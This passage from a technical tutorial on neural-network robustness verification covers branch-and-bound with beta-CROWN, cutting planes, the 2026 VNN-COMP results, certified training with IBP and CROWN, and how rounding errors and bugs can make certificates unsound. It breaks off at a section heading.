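4. Split the remaining cases again, until none is left or a counterexample turns up.

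Every allowed input belongs to at least one case, so the lowest bound over all the cases is a valid lower bound on the true margin. A verifier that runs out of time can still report this bound.

### Three cases for the two-neuron example

In the two-neuron example, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the true margin is 0.5. The backward pass gives these bounds:

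| Case | Linear lower bound | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| First neuron off | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| First neuron on | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| First on, second off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| First on, second on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

Splitting the first neuron certifies the case where it is off but leaves the overall bound at −0.5. When it is on, the linear bound is lowest at (1, 1), where the second neuron's input is 0 and the chord overestimates its output by 1. Splitting the second neuron in this case removes the error. The search ends with three cases, each with a bound of 0.5, so the overall bound is 0.5, which is exact.

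Two neurons have four on/off patterns, but the verifier needed only three cases because it never split the second neuron where the first was off. With many unstable neurons, the search is practical only if the lower bound becomes positive in most cases after a few splits.

### Putting a split into the backward pass

Fixing a neuron removes its relaxation, but an ordinary backward pass still minimises over the whole perturbation set, including inputs that belong to other cases. This caused no problem in the two-neuron example, but it does in the earlier one-neuron example, where the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.25 for x in [−1, 2]. With the neuron fixed on, the margin is 0.25 + 0.5x, which falls to −0.25 at x = −1, where the neuron is actually off. With the neuron fixed off, the margin is 0.25 − 0.5x, which falls to −0.75 at x = 2, where the neuron is actually on. The overall bound is the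 lower of the two, −0.75, even though no unstable neuron is left and the true minimum margin is 0.25.

Here a verifier could simply cut the interval at zero. In an image classifier, however, a neuron's input usually combines many pixels, and the images that switch it on do not form a box, so the formula for the minimum no longer applies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 for each split. Where the neuron is on, z is at least 0, so subtracting βz cannot raise the margin. In the example this gives

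m(x) ≥ (0.5 − β)x + 0.25

and β = 0.5 makes the bound exactly 0.25. Where the neuron is off, the verifier adds βz instead, and β = 0.5 is again exact.

In a deeper network, only the coefficient on the split neuron's input changes. If the neuron's output has coefficient a, its input gets coefficient a − β when the neuron is on and β when it is off. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, so β-CROWN can raise the bound by gradient ascent on the multipliers β and the slopes together, whereas α-CROWN optimizes only the slopes.

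The multipliers also reveal impossible cases. In the earlier four-neuron example, two neurons have inputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. These inputs always add up to −2, so the neurons cannot both be on. If a verifier tries that case and gives both splits the same multiplier β, the bound contains the term 2β, which grows without limit as β increases.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. Once every unstable neuron is split, that program contains no relaxation, so the bound is the exact minimum for that case. Branch and bound is therefore complete with β-CROWN but not with plain CROWN.

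The convex relaxation barrier still limits β-CROWN within each case if the pre-activation bounds are fixed. But in practice, many fast, loose bounds can certify more images than a single slow, tight one. The table compares β-CROWN with OptC2V, which uses the tighter single-neuron relaxation from the previous section but does not split. It gives percentages of 1,000 MNIST images and average times.

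| Network | CROWN | OptC2V | β-CROWN with splitting | Survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 16.0 | 42.9 (137 s) | 69.9 (102 s) | 84.2 |
| 9×100 | 18.2 | 38.4 (759 s) | 62.0 (103 s) | 82.0 |
| 9×200 | 25.9 | 52.8 (3,451 s) | 73.5 (95 s) | 91.1 |
| ConvSmall | 15.8 | 43.6 (55 s) | 72.7 (7 s) | 73.2 |
| ConvBig | 71.1 | 77.1 (102 s) | 79.3 (3 s) | 80.4 |

On ConvSmall, splitting leaves only 0.5% of the images undecided. For the first three rows, the verifier spent 80% of its time budget computing some pre-activation bounds with a mixed-integer solver, so those results are only partly due to splitting.

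The choice of which neuron to split also matters. A common rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching takes BaBSR's best few candidates, computes the bounds each would give and picks the best candidate. On one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the average number of cases from 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 seconds to 118.

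### Mixed-integer solvers and cutting planes

Instead of writing its own search, a verifier can hand the problem to a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, these constraints force h = z, and if δ = 0, they force h = 0. If δ may be any number between 0 and 1, they describe the triangle relaxation.

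The solver also uses branch and bound, splitting on the δ variables and solving a linear program for each case. This is slow, but these solvers are good at finding cutting planes, or cuts, which are linear constraints that every actual solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 from the previous section is a cut for the two-neuron example.

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which adds cuts to the backward pass the same way β-CROWN adds splits. Since h₁ + h₂ − 2 is never positive, adding γ(h₁ + h₂ − 2) to the margin cannot raise it for any γ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, the h₁ and h₂ terms cancel and leave 0.5, the true margin, without any splitting. A cut can also involve the δ variables and neurons from several layers.

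GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a commercial mixed-integer solver whose branching is switched off. The solver runs on ordinary processors while the main search runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and the search adds new cuts as they arrive. The verifier works on the easiest cases first so that it can use the stronger cuts found later on the hardest ones.

On large networks, the mixed-integer solver may run out of time before finding any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, which derives cuts from the search itself. If BICCOS certifies the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on, which gives the cut δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. The cut can tighten bounds in parts of the search that have not yet split either neuron.

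BICCOS also tries to shorten its cuts. If the proof works with neuron 3 off regardless of neuron 1's state, the cut becomes δ₃ = 1, which rules out half of all on and off patterns instead of a quarter. Before the main search, BICCOS grows several small search trees from different starting neurons to collect more cuts. In the two-neuron example, one tree certifies the case where the first neuron is off, and another the case where the second is off. Only the case with both on remains, and its bound is 0.5.

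Unlike an ordinary cut, a BICCOS cut can exclude real inputs, but only ones the search has already proved safe. A bound computed with such a cut covers only the remaining inputs. To bound the margin over the whole set, the verifier must take the lowest of this bound and the bounds for the cases it has already certified.

### Fewer cases or faster cases

A tighter starting bound can make the search much smaller. Suppose each split raises the bound by 0.1. A search that starts at −2 needs about 20 levels of splits and a million cases, while one that starts at −1 needs 10 levels and a thousand cases. The tighter method is faster overall unless it takes about a thousand times as long per case.

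Real searches are less regular, but the same trade-off appears in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a CIFAR-10 network, which used 100 properties with a one-hour limit per property. Active Set solves the tighter single-neuron relaxation on a GPU. In the fourth row, a mixed-integer solver uses the pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN. Dividing the average time by the average number of cases gives a rough time per case.

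| Verifier | Average cases | Average time | Time per case | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 1,021 | 2,368 s | 2.3 s | 36% |
| BaBSR with Active Set | 12,005 | 382 s | 32 ms | 7% |
| β-CROWN | 208,018 | 118 s | 0.6 ms | 3% |
| α-CROWN with mixed-integer solver | 8,523 | 336 s | 39 ms | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 2,581 | 4 s | 1.6 ms | 0% |

The first row has few cases mainly because the verifier often ran out of time. β-CROWN examined far more cases than the mixed-integer solver but took about a third of the time. GCP-CROWN needed only about one-eightieth as many cases as β-CROWN, and each case took only about three times as long.

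Cuts help less on some other networks. On CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, they raised verified accuracy only from 46.5% to 48.5%, although the network still classified 65% of the images correctly under the attack. The average time rose from 32 to 58 seconds.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also divide the perturbation set, for example by halving the range of one input coordinate. The smaller boxes give tighter pre-activation bounds and often fewer unstable neurons. In the two-neuron example, halving the range of x₁ raises CROWN's bound from −0.5 to −0.17. Halving both ranges makes four boxes and raises it to 0, and halving them again raises it to 0.25. Each further halving cuts the gap in half but never closes it, because the neurons switch along diagonal lines while the boxes have vertical and horizontal sides. By contrast, splitting on neurons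 gave the exact answer with three cases.

Input splitting works with any activation function and suits networks with few inputs. The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. Some properties took days in the original tests, but in 2026 three programs solved all 186, each within a 116-second limit. Input splitting alone is unworkable for images, because halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes.

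### The 2026 competition

The annual contest, VNN-COMP, shows how far these methods had come by July 2026. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner and colleagues ran thirteen tools on cloud machines of equal cost, usually with at most six hours per benchmark. A special rule covered counterexamples that hold only within a small numerical tolerance. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so large benchmarks counted no more than small ones.

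| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN combines β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Wehbe and Bak built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Simple methods thus found most of the counterexamples but only about a quarter of the proofs.

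These are α,β-CROWN's results on the main image-classification benchmarks, with SuperSimple's proofs for comparison. A dash means the organisers list no result for SuperSimple.

| Benchmark | Instances | Certified | Refuted | Unsolved | Certified by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 0 |
| Certified-training networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 | 0 |
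| CORA (MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 | 21 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 | – |

The benchmarks' designers chose the images, so these numbers are not verified accuracies. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they left out images that plain CROWN could certify, which helps explain SuperSimple's zeros. For the vision transformers, they also left out images with known adversarial examples. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but the designers warn that this benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track.

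The certified-training benchmark uses six networks trained to be easy to certify. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, or 5%. Kaulen then picked 60 instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. The competition allowed an average of six minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 unsolved.

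The timeouts make two of these networks hard to compare. Both are CIFAR-10 classifiers evaluated at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and one is a wider version of the other. The narrower network has a verified accuracy of 66.0%, and 6.6% of the images timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6%. The wider network has a verified accuracy of only 60.3%, but 14.3% of the images timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6% and it may be the more robust of the two.

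### Network size and memory

In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that verifiers based on branch and bound were limited to models far smaller than those used on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The largest network in the 2026 contest, VGG16, is an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN certified all 18 of its instances. These instances allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

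Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification will be. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. Transformers multiply neuron values and use softmax inside the network, so fixing a few neurons as on or off does not make them linear. Branch and bound can still tighten the bounds, but completeness is hard to guarantee.

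Memory is another limit, since standard programs keep all the weights and bounding coefficients on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways of spreading them over two GPUs. One of these, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the coefficients. On a test network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, however, the program uses IBP for some pre-activation bounds to avoid communication between the GPUs. The bounds stayed sound, but on a six-layer network they were off by up to about 790.

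Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights across GPUs and reassembles each layer when the backward pass reaches it. It gives exactly the same bounds as running on one GPU. With CROWN alone, it lowered peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with at least 4,096 neurons per layer.

Sharding the weights saved no memory during branch and bound, because each case in a batch needs its own α slopes, and these take up most of the memory. For one MNIST network the weights took 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. α-CROWN also certified a property of a large CIFAR-100 network on the two GPUs, but it did so before any splitting began. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes among GPUs next, and giving each GPU its own part of the input region to search.

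## Can a network be trained to have tight bounds?

Training can make a network's certified bounds far tighter, but it usually lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered inputs. The standard method, certified training, computes lower bounds on the margins of each training image and adjusts the weights to raise those bounds.

### Putting the bound in the loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

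ln(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j))

with one term for each wrong class j. The loss falls when any margin m_j rises. Certified training replaces each margin with its certified lower bound L_j. No allowed change to the image can cause a larger loss than this, because no margin can fall below its bound. A backward pass consists of simple arithmetic, so a program can differentiate the new loss with respect to the weights and train as usual. The radius normally starts near zero and grows during the first part of training.

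In the two-neuron example at ε = 1, the loss is 0.08 at the original input and 0.47 at the worst input. Certified training would use a loss of 0.97 with CROWN's bound or 1.70 with IBP's.

Since L equals the true margin minus the gap, training can raise L by increasing the true margin or by shrinking the gap. Raising the constant 2.5 in the example to 3.5 would add 1 to the true margin and leave the gap alone. To shrink the gap, training can weaken the first-layer weights on x₂. Suppose the neurons' inputs are x₁ + t·x₂ and x₁ − t·x₂, with t between 0 and 1:

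| Weight t | True margin | CROWN bound | IBP bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CROWN's gap is t and IBP's is 2t. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss at inputs found by an attack, would leave t unchanged, because t does not affect the margin at a worst input such as (1, 0). Certified training pushes t towards zero. At t = 0 both bounds are exact, but the network ignores x₂ and will make mistakes wherever the right answer depends on x₂.

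Both effects appear in the MNIST results of Salman and colleagues at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. With the best possible lines, the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound had a certified error of 17.24%, 44 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's. Its true error was 14.45%, 2 to 20 points lower than the other network's, so better true robustness accounts for that much of the difference and tighter bounds account for the remaining 24 to 43 points.

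At larger training radii, the certified error came even closer to the true error, but the network misclassified more of the unaltered images:

| Training radius | Misclassified without changes | True robust error | Certified error, best lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% |
| 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% |
| 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% |
| 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% |

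### Penalising the gap itself

Zhu and colleagues add two penalties to the certified training loss to reduce the gap. One is their estimate of the gap, which is the real network's margin at the input where the linear bound is lowest, minus the bound. This penalty can shrink without the bound rising if the real margin drops, so it works only alongside the main loss.

The other penalty pushes the network towards the condition for an exact bound, which is that every line meets its ReLU at the input where the linear bound is lowest. When the real network runs on that input, each unstable neuron's pre-activation is some distance from the nearest point where its line meets the ReLU, and the penalty is the average of these distances. In the example above, both penalties equal t, so minimising either one would remove the gap.

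Each cell in the table gives the percentage of test images before and after adding the penalties to training with Wong and Kolter's bound.

| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Certified error | Error under PGD | Error without changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 100, 0.1 | 14.85 → 13.32 | 10.9 → 10.9 | 3.65 → 4.73 |
| MNIST, two layers of 100, 0.3 | 61.39 → 56.05 | 49.4 → 44.3 | 33.16 → 26.10 |
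| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.1 | 4.47 → 3.65 | 2.4 → 2.2 | 1.19 → 1.09 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 53.19 → 51.52 | 48.0 → 47.0 | 38.19 → 37.30 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 2/255 | 45.78 → 45.19 | 38.5 → 38.8 | 29.42 → 29.76 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 74.04 → 73.74 | 68.8 → 68.5 | 59.73 → 59.82 |

In the first row, the certified error fell by 1.5 points while the error under attack stayed the same, which suggests that the bounds became tighter. In the second row, both errors fell by about 5 points, so most of the improvement probably came from a more robust network. The gains are small on the large CIFAR-10 network, but on the two-layer networks the certified error fell by 10.3% and 8.7% in relative terms. Salman and colleagues achieved comparable gains by solving a linear program for every neuron, whereas these results still used the fast verifier.

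The penalties need careful weighting. On the small CIFAR-10 network, using the first penalty alone with a weight of 1 raised the certified error to 59% and the ordinary error to 53%. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues trained ten small MNIST networks five times each. The second penalty lowered the average certified error on nine of them, often by less than the variation between runs.

A more direct approach is to penalise unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2018 with their RS loss, to speed up exact verification. Their best certified error on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 was 4.40%, compared with 3.65% for Zhu and colleagues' small convolutional network. Removing unstable neurons is also more than tightness requires, since a bound can be exact even when many neurons are unstable.

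IBP-R, a later method, combines adversarial training with a penalty on the area of each neuron's relaxation. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports that a network trained this way can be certified on 60.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and classifies 79.6% of the unaltered images correctly. With the mixed methods described below, about 3 percentage points more of the images can be certified, at nearly the same accuracy.

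### Why looser bounds often train better

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* found that tighter bounds were worse for training, even though they overstate the worst-case loss by less. For each of five relaxations, it trained a convolutional network on the relaxation's bounds and then certified the network with the same relaxation, using radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. "Tightness" is the paper's area-under-the-curve measure for one normally trained network, and higher is tighter. hBox replaces each unstable neuron with the constants 0 and u but treats everything else exactly.

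| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The problem must lie in the search for good weights. hBox's bounds are always at least as tight as IBP's, so hBox would certify at least as many images on the IBP-trained network as IBP does. A perfect optimiser using hBox could therefore do at least as well by choosing those same weights, but gradient descent ended at weights that certified a smaller share of images.

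The paper's explanation depends on the two properties in the middle columns. A relaxation is discontinuous if a tiny change in the weights can make its bound jump. For example, the output 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x ranges over [−1, 1] and w is a weight near zero, has a true minimum of 1. When w is just below zero, CROWN uses the lower line of slope 0 and gets exactly 1. When w is just above zero, it switches to slope 1 and the bound drops to about 0. The gradient just below w = 0 is zero, so it does not reflect the drop. IBP and Fast-Lin have no such jumps, because their lines change gradually as a neuron becomes stable.

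Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, IBP's bound is piecewise linear in δ. Fast-Lin's chords have slope u/(u − l), and both l and u depend on δ, so its bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows with every layer. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000 for Fast-Lin and CROWN, and 20,100 for CROWN-IBP. These are worst-case limits, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

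This account fits the table, since only IBP has both favourable properties, but five relaxations that differ in several ways at once are limited evidence. A more controlled test in the same paper starts from IBP and widens every interval before each ReLU layer. Widening by 2 on each side lowered the certified share on MNIST from about 85% to 73%. A variant that widened by less than 2, but by an amount that jumped at a few places, reached 78%, while one with many jumps reached only 25%. So tightness helps in training unless it comes with too many discontinuities. The experiment did not test sensitivity.

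Removing the bad properties from a tight relaxation has proved difficult. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 stops the switching but creates a new jump where a neuron turns off for good. Using slope 1 for those neurons too makes the bound continuous but much looser. Both versions produced worse networks than CROWN, and none of the modifications tested in the paper beat IBP. De Palma points to a 2025 method by Balauca and colleagues that leaves the relaxation unchanged and smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights. This turns a jump into a gradual change that gradient descent can follow.

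The advantage of loose bounds also depends on the radius and the training schedule. The usual CROWN-IBP recipe starts with the tighter bound and gradually moves to IBP, and in Zhu and colleagues' comparison it beat pure IBP on MNIST and at both CIFAR-10 radii. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automatic search to choose how much weight the tighter bound keeps at the end of training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a higher final weight gave better certified accuracy, while at 8/255 the weight had to be close to zero.

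### How IBP training changes a network

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* shows that, for two linear layers without a ReLU between them, IBP is exact on every box if and only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its two weights. In the two-neuron example, x₂ reaches the margin through one neuron with weight −t and through the other with weight t, so the condition holds only when t is zero. For any other t, the two effects cancel when both neurons are on, but IBP does not account for the cancellation.

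This condition is restrictive. If the two layers together form a d-by-d matrix and no weight is zero, one can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of its d² entries, or 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100.

The paper's tightness ratio, which is 1 when IBP is exact, shrinks polynomially with width and exponentially with depth at random initialisation. IBP training raises it almost to 1 but lowers ordinary accuracy. Methods that mix IBP with attacks raise it less and get better results, so very tight IBP bounds are not necessary for robustness. Training without IBP barely changes the ratio. Because wider networks have more neurons to spare, the restriction also helps explain why they reached higher certified accuracy in these experiments and deeper ones did not.

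In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) also found that more than 95% of the neurons in a normally trained network were unstable, while most of those in an IBP-trained network were always off. A neuron that is always off adds no error and blocks perturbations, but it also carries no information about the image and passes no gradient back during training.

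Their remedy is ParamRamp, an activation function that flattens again above a height learned separately for each neuron. A neuron can then be insensitive to small changes at a useful positive value, not only near zero. With IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, replacing ReLU with ParamRamp reduced the certified error from 55.2% to 47.8% and the ordinary error from 39.2% to 34.2%. At 8/255 both errors fell by about 3 to 4 points.

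### When CROWN is looser than IBP

CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP, but on IBP-trained networks IBP's can be tighter. Lyu and colleagues trace this to CROWN's rule for the lower line. IBP is equivalent to a backward pass that bounds an unstable neuron's output by the flat lines 0 and u. CROWN's upper line is a chord that never rises above u, so it is at least as tight as IBP's. But CROWN's lower line can have slope 1, which puts it below IBP's for every negative input.

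If the verifier always uses slope 0 instead, both of its lines are at least as tight as IBP's over the whole range. Lyu and colleagues prove that the final bounds are then never looser than IBP's. They compared the two rules on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP and evaluated at 8/255. LBP, their faster version of CROWN, carries linear bounds forward one layer at a time.

| Method | Certified error, CROWN's rule | Average bound, CROWN's rule | Certified error, slope 0 | Average bound, slope 0 |
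|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.0 | 70.01% | 2.152 |
| LBP | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.128 |

Plain IBP had a certified error of 70.10% and an average bound of 2.125. LBP's results were very poor with the wrong lower lines, and the right ones improved on IBP by at most a tenth of a point. Most of this network's neurons were always off, and all the methods use the same lines for those neurons. Full CROWN needed too much memory for this network, so the experiment covers only related methods that need less, although the theorem also applies to CROWN.

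CROWN's own rule usually gave tighter bounds than slope 0 on a normally trained MNIST network, so slope 0 is not a better rule in general. On an IBP-trained network, α-CROWN can start from slope 0 and improve on it.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The leading methods for ReLU networks and ℓ∞ perturbations now combine adversarial training with IBP. CC-IBP computes the loss from a weighted average of the margin that an attack finds and IBP's lower bound. In the two-neuron example, the worst input has margin 0.5 and IBP's bound is −1.5, so a weight of 0.25 on the bound gives a training margin of 0. MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead of the two margins. SABR runs IBP on a small box around the input that an attack finds, instead of on the whole perturbation set.

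Neither the averaged margin nor SABR's margin is a valid lower bound. This does no harm during training because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Putting a low weight on IBP keeps the network closer to an adversarially trained one, which is more accurate but harder to certify. These methods therefore depend on branch and bound to certify inputs that IBP alone cannot.

Comparing one network per method can be misleading, because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ran 300 training trials per method and benchmark, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR was generally best at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP reached slightly higher certified accuracy than the other methods. At 8/255, all the methods performed similarly, though plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, the oldest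 of them, were still the best choices for higher ordinary accuracy.

Better tuning also raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, an older method, by almost 6 points at 2/255 over the best published figures. Part of the gain came from keeping some weight on the ordinary loss throughout training, which later work had dropped. Some of the progress credited to newer methods may therefore come from more careful tuning.

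### The cost in accuracy

De Palma improves on the mixed methods by first training a "teacher" network adversarially, then training a "student" network of the same architecture with CC-IBP and an added penalty that keeps the activations in its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. In the table, "survive attack" means surviving AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and the certified figures cover the first 500 test images of CIFAR-10.

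| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Correct without changes | Survive attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Student | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

Being able to certify most of the robust images lowers ordinary accuracy by 7 points at 2/255 and by 23 points at 8/255. The verifier used branch and bound with up to 600 seconds per image, so a fast, loose bound does not fully explain the teachers' near-zero results.

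The student networks have a verified accuracy of 64.4% at 2/255 and 35.1% at 8/255, averaged over six runs on the full test set. Without the teacher, CC-IBP reaches 63.5% and 34.9%, and its ordinary accuracy is 1 to 2 points lower. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 competition has a higher verified accuracy at 2/255, 66.0%, although De Palma describes the student networks' results as the best for certified training of ReLU networks. At 8/255, specialised architectures that limit the Lipschitz constant still do better than ReLU networks.

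Tighter verification could improve the 8/255 result only slightly. On average, 36.4% of the images survive the attack and 35.1% are certified, so a perfect verifier could add at most about 1.4 points. Further progress has to come from more robust and more accurate networks. The theorem that networks with nearly exact IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function suggests that such networks could exist, but training has not produced them for photographs.

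Even the current figures may be somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate validation images instead, every method's trade-offs on CIFAR-10 became worse at both radii.

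## Can a reported lower bound be trusted?

A certified lower bound can never exceed the true margin, but a program can report a number that does. Such a number is an error, even if it looks like a tighter bound, because some allowed input has a smaller margin.

A simple bug could make the reported bound wrong in the two-neuron example. CROWN must replace both ReLUs with their chords, which gives a bound of −0.5 at ε = 1. A program that mistakenly used the lower line with α = 0 would drop both ReLUs and report 2.5, although the true margin is 0.5. Running the network at (1, 0) gives 0.5, which exposes the mistake. With α = 1, the same bug would give 0.5, which happens to be exact, so a correct answer on a test case does not prove that the program is correct.

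An attack shows that a reported lower bound is false only if it finds a margin below that bound. If the bound lies between the true minimum margin and the smallest margin the attack found, the attack doesn't reveal the error.

The risk matters most when the bound is close to zero. If a program's numbers can be off by 0.001, a reported bound of 2 still proves the prediction safe, but a bound of 0.0005 does not. Small positive bounds are common because branch and bound sets a case aside as soon as its bound is positive, and the binary search for a certified radius is designed to end where the bound is close to zero.

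### Rounding

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, a format with about 16 decimal digits. Evaluating it from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more binary digit than the format has. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

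Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a certificate false. They found MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that a complete verifier had certified but standard implementations of the same network misclassified after an allowed change. The computed worst-case margins were barely above zero. Changing one pixel by less than a millionth could shift the logits erratically, even though no ReLU switched on or off, and different implementations of the same layer usually gave slightly different outputs.

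A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its result is then valid for the ideal network, which computes with exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues list CROWN among the methods that handle rounding, but Jia and Rinard got wrong results from it.

Szász and colleagues prove that even a verifier that rounds carefully can report a bound that the network violates when it runs. Suppose the sum above is a margin. A verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1, with nothing to round, but a computer that adds in the first order gets 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the exact margin is 1. The verifier would have to cover every order of addition that the hardware might use, and on parallel hardware the order can change from run to run. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes much more computation,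 and they know of no verifier that is sound under these conditions. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic, because its rounding error has a known limit.

Adding n numbers in single precision, which keeps about 7 decimal digits, gives a rounding error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ × n times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006. The actual error is usually much smaller, but later layers can magnify it.

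### Bugs and mismatched networks

Ordinary programming mistakes can also make the verified network differ from the one in use. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that developers usually train a network in one program and export it to another format for the verifier. An exporter that records a single run can miss operations that only other inputs trigger. The two versions may also differ in how they pad the edges of an image, convert number formats or prepare the input. The certificate may then be correct for the exported network without guaranteeing anything about the original.

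Bugs in the verifier are sometimes easy to catch. The competition tool ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the values fall within the bounds it computed. A value outside those bounds proves that something is wrong.

### The competition's rule for close calls

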